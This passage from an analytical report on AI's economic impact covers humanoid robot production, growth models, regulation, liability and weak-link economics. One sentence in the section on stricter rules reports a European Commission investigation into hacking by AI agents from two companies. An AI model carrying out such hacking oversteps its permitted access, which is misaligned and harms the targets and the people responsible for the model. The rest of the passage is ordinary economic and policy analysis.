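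Safety near people is harder, partly because a humanoid has to balance. A fixed arm can work behind a fence and stop when someone opens the gate. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so an emergency switch that cuts the power could make the 59-kilogram Walker S3 fall on the person the switch was meant to protect. Wheels reduce this danger. In Leipzig, BMW Group is testing AEON, a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body. General Motors is testing arms and hands without legs, and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said "it's not clear that legs are" useful in a factory, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

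### Robots at work in late 2026

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 in all of 2025.

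Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint estimated more than 22,000 and another firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the total.

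Few general-purpose robots do a worker's job. In April, Denain and Rivière wrote that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. Conventional robots are far more common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026, so it doesn't seem to expect a sudden boom.

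Humanoid robot prices are already low. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for Optimus, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to company figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average price was therefore at most about $31,000, and probably less, since some of the revenue may come from other products. Buyers also have to pay for installation, repairs and the people who supervise the robots.

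The table shows some of the best-documented factory jobs. BMW supplied the figures for its plant, and most of the others come from the robots' makers.

| Robot and place | Task | Speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina, 2025 | Moving sheet metal parts | About 72 parts an hour on average | Not given |
| Aitu, Chinese garment factories, 2026 | Separating pieces of fabric | Not given | 3% of attempts, with one type of fabric |
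| G2, Chinese electronics maker, 2026 | Not specified | About 12.6 seconds a task | None in 2,283 tasks |
| G2, Chinese car safety supplier, 2026 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best, against 18 for a worker | Not given |

In the longest trial, at BMW, the robot was built by the American company Figure AI. BMW Group reports that it worked ten-hour shifts for ten months, moved over 90,000 parts and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. The speed in the table is based on the 1,250 operating hours given in daily.dev's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*. Those hours would fill only 125 ten-hour shifts, so the robot can't have been active for a full shift every working day. This average may understate the robot's top speed, because it handled only about three parts per car and had to wait for the next car. But in August 2026, BMW's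 logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, said the plant's humanoids were "still slower than humans".

The G2's perfect shift is the best result for reliability, but it was a single trial that the maker chose to publicise. Even with no failures in 2,283 tasks, the robot's true failure rate could be as high as about one in 760, or three a shift, and the perfect shift could have been luck. The seat-belt job shows that a robot can beat a person at one repetitive task, but it may not justify a humanoid, since a simpler machine could do the same. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

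Company targets are far ahead of this record. Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate, and Tesla won't deliver to other companies until around the end of 2027. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla disclosed neither its current output nor its orders. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that by September production had risen about tenfold over the preceding months, but the hands and the automated equipment were still causing trouble. UBTech opened a plant that month with a target of more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Lou expects companies to spend until 2028 proving that robots can do single tasks, and only then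 to combine several tasks on a larger scale.

### How long until there are 10 million?

If companies ship as many humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, they will ship about 55,000 this year. With those from earlier years, the stock will be roughly 75,000. If annual output then grows by a factor *g* each year and no robots wear out, the stock after *n* years is 75,000 + 55,000 × *g*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1). The factor *g* is 2 if output doubles every year and 4 if it doubles every six months. The last row uses the growth rate of electric cars between 2012 and 2022.

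| Output doubles every | Output in 2030 | Stock reaches 10 million | Stock reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 million | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |
| 12 months | 880,000 | Mid-2033 | Late 2036 |
| 19 months | 320,000 | Mid-2036 | 2041 |

Ten million would be twice the number of industrial robots in use today. The dates depend mainly on the growth rate. If only a tenth of today's humanoids count because the rest are for shows and laboratories, a stock that doubles every year reaches each total about three years later. Wear matters little as long as robots last a few years, because most of a fast-growing stock is new. If the stock doubles every year and robots last three years, wear delays each total by about two months. If robots wore out after a month, the stock would never be much larger than a month's production.

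Output of general-purpose robots has recently doubled about every six or seven months, but from a tiny base. Output of other products grew more slowly once companies were making them in large numbers.

| Product | Period | Annual output | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | 1900 to 1915 | 4,000 to 900,000 | About 2 years |
| Smartphones, world | 2007 to 2013 | 120 million to 1 billion | About 2 years |
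| Electric cars and plug-in hybrids, world | 2012 to 2022 | 120,000 to over 10 million | About 19 months |
| Military aircraft, United States | 1940 to 1944 | 6,000 to 96,000 | 1 year |

Even the American aircraft industry in the Second World War matched only the slower of the two original assumptions, annual doubling, and only for four years. Annual doubling would have to last almost seven years to reach 10 million humanoids and almost ten to reach 100 million. Aircraft counts understate the wartime effort because the planes also became larger, but growth had nearly stopped by 1944.

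The government achieved this by redirecting existing industry. It ended production of civilian cars in February 1942, and carmakers turned their plants and engineers to tanks, engines and aircraft. Conversion still took time. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941 but did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. Frequent design changes were one reason, since a production line works best when the product stays the same. Parts of Optimus are still changing, so Tesla could have a similar problem.

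Denain and Rivière compare how fast annual output grew before and after sudden rises in demand. American fighter production went from multiplying by 1.25 each year to multiplying by 2.8, and tank production from 2.57 to 4.47. In the cases closest to robotics, the rise in demand made the annual multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A robot that could do most manual work might attract more money than any of these products, but in peacetime no government is likely to order car factories to switch to making robots.

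They also looked for parts that could run out. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the tightest limit. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought them all. Dexterous hands would need many more small gears. Humanoid production would pass that limit in 2028 if it doubled every six months, or in 2030 if it doubled every year.

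Suppliers can expand, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Suppliers could therefore easily support annual doubling until 2030. Six-month doubling would take the industry close to its limit, and the robots would have to be useful enough for 14 million to sell in a single year.

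### Robots that build robots

These estimates assume that people run the factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider what would happen if AI and robots did the work. More robots could build more factories, which would make still more robots. A human workforce can't expand this way because each new worker takes about twenty years to grow up.

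Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots are ready. For example, an accountant who has lost her job to AI could wire a control cabinet while an AI system watches through her phone and corrects each mistake. They think this stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace these workers, and the robots and factories together could double about once a year with today's physical technology. Doubling times would shorten as the technology improved, and eventually tiny machines might build things almost atom by atom.

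The tenfold figure seems high. A factory that switches from one eight-hour shift to running around the clock can at most triple its output, and many already run more than one shift. The remaining factor of more than three would have to come from extra machines and better methods. AI could supply the methods quickly, but people would still have to build the machines. Welding also takes practice, so a novice can't do it well just by listening to instructions.

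Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses a different method and finds a similar doubling time for the robot stage. He starts with US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and on their machines and buildings. He then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes. It doesn't reinvest more because extra factories are of little use without workers to run them.

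*The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from Binder's more technical series, assumes production methods can change, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. These are maximum rates for an economy that has already automated everything. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, machinery and metals double within months, construction takes longer and utilities are the slowest.

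All of this depends on robots that can do the work. Binder argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, and operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. An AI able to do every remote job could control such machines too. But people are usually much slower through a remote-controlled robot than with their own hands, partly because they feel so little of what it touches. Their intelligence can't be what slows them down. Tesla's trouble with robot hands also suggests that better AI will not solve everything, though it could help engineers design better hands.

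Binder's calculation also depends on how long the robot lasts. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it wears out after 30 days, it saves only $21,600 and the factory loses money. Aitu estimates that its sewing robot takes about 18 months to pay for itself, roughly 13 times as long as the robot in Binder's example.

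Mining may be less of a problem than it seems. Binder puts it at only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. New mines are also slow to open, however. The International Energy Agency found that mines opened in the 2010s had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Most of that time went on exploration and planning, which AI and a surge of investment could shorten, and companies can also expand existing mines. A shortage of particular metals could still delay the first few doublings.

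Factory construction is a firmer constraint at the start. Denain and Rivière find that a new plant takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though companies can refit a car factory in six to ten months. A country that needs two years to build a factory can't double its robot output every six months for long unless it starts several rounds of factories before selling robots from the earlier ones. Chip factories could cause a similar delay. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* had thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, but on balance still expected fast growth.

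Skilled workers are scarce too. In *Lone Millwright*, Sankar (2026) argues that new factories are competing for welders, pipefitters and millwrights (who install and maintain machinery) just as many of them retire. Sankar is an investor and gives a one-sided case, but data centre developers face a similar shortage of electricians. Denain and Rivière estimate that just 40,000 construction workers could build enough robot factories to make 10 million humanoids a year. Many more workers would be needed to build the power stations, steelworks and chip factories that supply them, and people will have to do that work until robots can weld a pipe or pull a cable through a wall.

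## Which obstacles the cases share and how they are overcome

Few humanoid robots can do a factory worker's whole job, though they need no official permission to work in a factory. Many towns ban manufactured homes, even though the homes work well. The table compares the obstacles in all seven cases and treats building houses and building data centres separately. "Physical" covers both equipment shortages and the limits of machines.

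| Case | Main obstacle | Delay so far | Kind | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | Old mills that still worked, and little knowledge of better layouts | About 40 years | Physical and organisational | New plants, cheap credit, experienced designers |
| Software | Weak early tools, and time spent checking code | About 4 years | Organisational | Better models and more tests |
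| New medicines | Trials in patients | About 9 years per drug before an application | Biological, partly legal | Faster enrolment, no gaps between phases, accepted biomarkers |
| Medical practice | A licensed person has to approve decisions | About 9 years in radiology | Legal and organisational | Evidence from real patients, insurance, new licensing rules |
| Driverless taxis | Unreliable software at first, now permits and fleet size | 16 years to the first public service | Physical, now also legal | State laws, more cars, testing in snow |
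| Houses | Local land-use rules | About 50 years of weak productivity | Mostly legal | State laws that limit local vetoes |
| Data centres | Grid connections and power equipment | Months to several years per site | Physical, partly legal | Early orders, power generated on site |
| General-purpose robots | Hands, reliability and training data | About 60 years since the first factory robots | Physical | Durable parts, more recordings, new factories |

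The delays are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. The figure for medicines is the time each drug needs, while the figure for robots is counted from simple arms whose makers weren't trying to build a general-purpose machine.

The most common obstacle is a lack of evidence that a new method works safely outside a test. Programmers can get that evidence in minutes. Waymo needed millions of miles of driving, and drug companies need months or years of treating patients. Much of the difference in speed between the sectors comes from how long a mistake takes to discover and how much harm it does in the meantime.

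### Votes, money and waiting

New York could legalise driverless taxis in a single legislative session, and a town could allow manufactured homes at its next council meeting. Both products already work elsewhere, so either vote would have an effect quickly. A vote has much less effect when the technology isn't ready. Texas, for example, allowed driverless cars eight years before Tesla started its service there.

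Spending more can shorten other delays. Electrical transformers, robotaxis and robot factories arrive sooner if someone pays for more of them, although suppliers need time to expand. Money can also speed up enrolment in a drug trial, but it can't shorten the treatment.

The time saved by removing a delay also depends on whether it overlaps with a longer one. If a data centre needs a permit that takes one year and a transformer that takes two and a half, and the developer applies for the permit and orders the transformer on the same day, abolishing the permit saves no time. But a drug's review can't finish until the last trial has, so a faster review brings the drug to patients sooner.

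### When regulation gets the blame

Companies often blame regulators for delays that have other causes. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, thinks the biggest obstacle to AI in clinics is a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). His group promotes the testing of medical AI, so he has a reason to stress evidence. But radiologists make limited use of AI as an assistant even though the law allows it, which supports his view.

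Regulation alone doesn't explain some of the delays in other sectors either. Driverless taxis came no sooner to China than to the United States, and the construction company Katerra lost money even on buildings that already had permits.

Sometimes regulation is the obstacle. For example, Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsnarling the Red Tape* that automated track inspection can improve safety and efficiency on freight railways, but that regulatory barriers have slowed its adoption.

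### Do sandboxes work?

Regulators in more than 50 countries have set up sandboxes for financial companies, and the best evidence comes from the British one. According to *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, firms raised 15% more capital after they entered it, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. They also survived longer and patented more. Firms entered at different times, which helps the study separate the effect of the sandbox from general trends. According to the study, entry helps firms because it lowers the cost of dealing with regulators and gives investors more information about them.

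Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) are less positive about the firms that take part, finding no evidence that their momentum increased significantly after their time in the British sandbox. However, when one start-up took part, more start-ups entered its industry and raised more money. Both studies mostly measure how companies do, which is a poor guide to whether customers are better off or safer.

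The results may not carry over to medicine, because a hospital can't undo a wrong dose the way a bank can refund a faulty payment. Sandboxes are also too small to reveal rare errors. If an AI treats 1,000 patients without serious harm, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 330, or about 3,000 people in a million.

A sandbox can also lead to new rules. Utah's AI office is using its tests to study where the state might need more regulation (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). The European Commission proposed a recommendation on national sandboxes in September 2026, but it would not bind governments (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*).

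The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. The Center for American Progress objects in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) that the bill would allow deregulation far beyond AI. The think tank generally favours regulation, but the bill would let companies renew waivers for a total of ten years, which is long for an experiment.

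### Friendlier places and emergencies

A company can also move to a place with looser rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because Uber had refused to get a permit. The next day Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later one of Uber's cars killed the pedestrian in Tempe, and the same governor suspended its tests. Competition between the states had let Uber avoid California's permit requirement within a day, but its software still wasn't ready.

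Starting in a place with lighter regulation helps more when the results can be used elsewhere. Many companies run their first human trials in Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them, and the FDA can accept the data. A taxi service has to operate where its riders are, so Waymo needs permission in every state where it wants to run one, though its safety record in Arizona can help persuade officials elsewhere.

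Emergencies can remove legal obstacles even faster. In March 2020 the US government let Medicare pay for video appointments with patients at home, and many states let doctors treat patients across state lines. The US health department counted 52.7 million Medicare telehealth visits in 2020, up from about 840,000 the year before. Fear of infection raised demand, but such a large increase within months suggests that the rules had also been a major obstacle. Video calls already worked, whereas the Covid-19 vaccines also needed money and a fast-spreading disease to get through their trials. Congress has since extended Medicare's emergency rules several times but has left most of them temporary.

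Military exemptions are usually narrower. In December 2017 Congress let the Pentagon ask the FDA for faster reviews of treatments for soldiers. Seven months later the FDA authorised a French freeze-dried plasma, which medics can use where they have no freezer. The authorisation didn't cover civilian ambulances. Similarly, an army could use driverless trucks on its bases and collect useful data, but companies would still need permission to run their own on public roads.

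### AI that does the paperwork

Chaudhri and colleagues suggest using AI to turn legal text into structured rules that state who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. A computer can then check an application against any rule that is precise enough. The company Symbium has done this for parts of California's rules on home solar panels, and Bakersfield launched an instant permitting system in 2025.

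This works best for rules that need no human interpretation or outside measurement. A program can check the size of a cable on a drawing, but it can't decide whether a new apartment block suits the character of a neighbourhood. Chaudhri and colleagues also warn that computers could entrench bad rules by making them easier to follow. Some changes, such as a deadline after which an application counts as approved, need legislation whatever the software can do.

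Virginia began using AI agents in 2025 to search its regulations for contradictions and redundancies. The state reports that it has cut its regulatory requirements substantially, but much of the reduction came before the AI system, so it is mainly evidence of what determined officials can do.

Opponents can use AI too. A British company called Objector sells residents AI-written objections to planning applications. If AI makes both applications and objections easier to write, officials will have more of them to read, and the wait could get longer unless officials use AI themselves.

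### What do accumulated rules cost?

Chaudhri and colleagues cite an estimate that federal regulation has slowed American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. The estimate comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020), which covers 22 industries between 1977 and 2012. The paper measures how heavily the government regulated each industry by analysing the text of federal rules. It then uses a growth model to estimate that, if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, a difference of $4 trillion, or about $13,000 per person.

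Patrick McLaughlin co-wrote both papers. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours deregulation, published an earlier version of the estimate. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings ‘Trickle Down’ Illogic to Regulatory ‘Costs’ Estimates* criticises that version from a pro-regulation position. It points out that the data count words such as "shall" and "must", and that the estimate leaves out the benefits of regulation. In a word count, a rule about the colour of a form counts the same as a rule that shuts down a factory. If a safety rule prevents a death, most of the benefit does not appear in economic output.

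The critics' main example is a 1978 rule on cotton dust, which causes a serious lung disease. Cases among American textile workers fell from about 50,000 in the early 1970s to around 700 in the mid-1980s. The industry's productivity growth also rose from about 2.5% to 3.5% a year, because companies bought new machines to comply. Some might have bought the machines anyway, but the example shows that a rule can speed up investment as well as slow it.

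The estimate is also a limited guide to AI because it covers only federal rules, so it misses most of the legal obstacles in the table, such as town zoning, medical licences and state bans on driverless cars. The total cost of regulation could therefore be higher than the estimate, though the net cost could be much lower once the benefits are included.

### Who pays for harm?

Suppose a hospital saves $10 per scan by letting software read scans alone. If the software causes one serious injury, costing $500,000, in every 100,000 scans, the expected cost is $5 per scan and the hospital still saves money. If it causes one in every 10,000, the expected cost is $50 per scan. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right will charge for the higher one or refuse to cover the software. Adoption can therefore stall even when the software is safe enough, and clearer evidence or a manufacturer's promise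 to pay for injuries could allow it to resume.

Small aircraft are a useful precedent for liability reform. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna restarted production two years later. American output of general aviation aircraft roughly tripled by 2000 but remained far below its 1978 peak, so liability was probably only part of the problem. The law both reduced liability and made it more predictable, so it is hard to know which change helped more.

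The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes liability for software clearer without reducing it. Software now counts as a product, and manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. While a manufacturer controls a product, it is also responsible for faulty updates and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. It can't use a contract to escape a claim, so a waiver like the one in Doctronic's terms would not protect it.

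If a driverless taxi in Europe breaks a cyclist's wrist, the cyclist can ask the court to make the company disclose its data. If the technology still makes the case too hard to prove, but a defect is likely, the court must presume that the car was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This could help with small claims that would otherwise cost too much to prove.

The directive covers injuries and damage to private property and private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer. It also doesn't cover a robot's damage to a factory's machines. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Inside Privacy, most countries that had published their plans by August were keeping this defence, but Finland's draft left it out.

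EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that day. By mid-August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people will generally have to rely on older law, so companies there will not know exactly what they owe. The directive may make buyers such as hospitals more willing to buy AI, since the maker has to pay for its defects, but it may also make the maker wait longer before selling it.

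In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate 2022 proposal specifically on AI liability. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Two American bills from 2025, neither of which has become law, would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use their systems, as long as the developers publish how the systems work and where they fail. This would leave more of the risk with doctors, which could make them more reluctant to use AI.

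Insurers have moved faster than Congress. In July 2025 the organisation that writes standard American insurance policies published forms that exclude harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a year later insurers had made 4,078 state filings connected with such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force. Under the broadest form, a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later injury claim connected with that estimate. The count comes from a company that sells insurance to contractors, and it covers filings, so it doesn't show how many builders' policies contain the exclusion.

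Some insurers may charge for AI risk instead of excluding it, because customers who use AI every day could take their business elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Insurance against hacking developed in a similar way. Ordinary policies first covered hacking by default, then excluded it, and insurers later sold separate cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. If AI follows the same path, the exclusions could be a temporary obstacle.

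### Faster change could bring stricter rules

Rapid AI progress could also create new obstacles. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the technology trade association CCIA (2026) found interest in AI regulation among both parties in the states. The three states' laws require AI developers to disclose information, plan for safety and report incidents. Because they apply to developers, they won't directly stop a hospital or a builder from using AI. The November votes against data centres and the union campaigns against driverless trucks are more direct obstacles, and both could grow if AI raises electricity bills or puts many people out of work.

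The trend is mixed. The EU delayed a core part of its AI Act in 2026, even as the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. But a serious accident could change the politics quickly. Chaudhri and colleagues explain that officials usually suffer more for allowing something harmful than for delaying something useful, because accident victims are easier to see. Patients who die waiting for a better drug, for example, seldom appear in the news.

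The delay can also save lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. She was still refusing a year later, when doctors in other countries found that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that their products are effective as well as safe. That law is one reason new medicines now spend years in trials.

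## How far slow sectors hold back the whole economy

If AI made software, accounting and advertising ten times as productive while building, nursing and trucking stayed as they are, the economy would grow by much less than tenfold, because people would still want houses, hospital care and deliveries. Cowen's case for slow growth relies partly on Baumol's cost disease, which explains why industries with slow productivity growth become a larger share of the economy.

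### Baumol's cost disease

A barber takes about as long to cut hair as in 1900, while a shirt factory makes many more shirts per hour of work. Barbers' wages have risen anyway, because barbers would otherwise have left for better-paid jobs. A haircut therefore costs far more relative to a shirt than it used to. People have kept buying haircuts instead of switching to more shirts, so they spend a larger share of their income on whatever has become relatively expensive.

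*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, illustrates the effect with an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and construction no faster, total output may only double.

An economy's growth is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. A sector that improves by 10% a year adds 7.5 percentage points to total growth when it receives 75% of spending, but only 2.3 points when it receives 23%. Living standards can still rise a lot while total growth is slow, as Coey (2025) points out. A family with excellent free tutoring and legal advice is better off even if its rent hasn't fallen.

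### How much could output rise?

Economists often describe such an economy with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*w* × *F*^*r* + (1 − *w*) × *S*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is total output, *F* is the output of the fast sectors and *S* is the output of the slow ones. All three equal 1 today. The weight *w* is the fast sectors' share of today's spending, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of output. If σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *F*^*r* shrinks towards zero as *F* grows, and total output has a ceiling that depends on *S*. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes *F*^*w* × *S*^(1 − *w*), which has no ceiling.

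An example economy has 100 workers, 75 in the fast sectors and 25 in the slow ones, and people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions (σ = 0). If AI makes the 75 workers *A* times as productive and the productivity of the other 25 doesn't change, producing today's output takes only 75/*A* + 25 workers. With *A* = 10, that is 32.5 workers. The other 67.5 can make more of both kinds of output in the same proportions, which raises total output to 100/32.5, or about 3.1 times today's.

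If productivity in the fast sectors rises by a factor of *A*, and the economy needs fast and slow output in fixed proportions, total output rises by a factor of 1/(0.75/*A* + 0.25), which can never exceed 4. Even if the fast sectors needed no workers, the slow ones would have 100, only four times as many as now. With an elasticity of substitution of one, total output would rise by a factor of *A* to the power 0.75, which is about 5.6 for *A* = 10 and has no upper limit as *A* grows.

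In the fixed-proportions case, the slow sectors' share of workers rises from 25% to 77%, which means about 52 of every 100 workers move into them. If those workers can't move, the gain is much smaller.

| Elasticity (σ) | *A* = 10, workers move | Ceiling, workers move | *A* = 10, workers stay | Ceiling, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 times | 4 times | 1 time (no gain) | 1 time (no gain) |
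| 0.3 | 3.7 times | 7.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 4.2 times | 16 times | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | None | 5.6 times | None |

Regulated sectors can hold back the economy by failing to become more efficient or by failing to expand. A building firm that never becomes more efficient can still build four times as many houses with four times as many workers, but not if the town limits the number of houses. Licensing has a similar effect when it keeps a laid-off accountant from retraining as a nurse within a reasonable time.

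The ceiling also depends on the size of the slow part. With fixed proportions, it would be 3.3 times today's output if the slow part were 30% of the economy, which is about the share of the regulated physical sectors in the United States. It would be 2.5 times if the slow part were 40%, roughly the share with housing included.

### How fast could it rise?

A ceiling limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly. If output quadrupled over ten years, it would grow by about 15% a year, faster than in any decade of American history. Quadrupling in five years would take growth of 32% a year, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth. Over 40 years, it would take only 3.5% a year.

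If builders and hospitals never improve, they will limit how much AI can eventually raise total output. But if software firms, banks and shops take 40 years to adopt AI, growth will stay ordinary however high that limit is.

### Growth models with weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same kind of function to tasks instead of sectors. Every task is necessary, so the ones people still do limit total output. Automating more tasks gives the owners of machines a larger share of income, but the automated tasks also become cheap, which reduces their share of spending. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines end up doing nearly all tasks, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two thirds of all income.

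Research can have weak links too. If AI analyses the data but people still have to run the experiments, a single round of automation gives a one-off boost, and then the number of researchers limits progress again. In the model, growth explodes if machines can do every task. With an elasticity of one, it can explode while people still do some of the work.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They chose this figure partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. The history of computers also supports a low figure. A chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing power were a good substitute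 for other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all work that a person can do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth. In both cases, everyone else's work stays the same and displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. If they did, and were equally good at them, the gain from automating computer work would be about 78%.

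The paper has two scenarios for the future:

| Scenario | Annual growth | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the trend of past automation | Rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075 | 13% above the old trend in 2060 |
| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | Starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040 | Becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

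The model's prediction of infinite income is unrealistic, but the slow approach to it is informative. Even when every machine improves as fast as computers have, the weak links delay the explosion by decades. In the slow scenario, the results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need a person.

The historical estimates behind these scenarios are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade. Based on those estimates, machines in the private business sector improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation went half as fast as estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

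Critics also think the model leaves out what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that a new idea in the model improves all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it relies on data from decades when no software could do a programmer's work. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the fast scenario, apparently from a later version of the paper. The blogger expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then.

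Coey's point about bottlenecks is persuasive for some slow sectors. Tesla, for example, has good reason to work on its robot's hands first. But research on house building can't remove the need for a town's permission to build.

Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Jones points out that an attacker only has to break one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

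### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three arguments for growth of 30% a year or more and assesses nine against it. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

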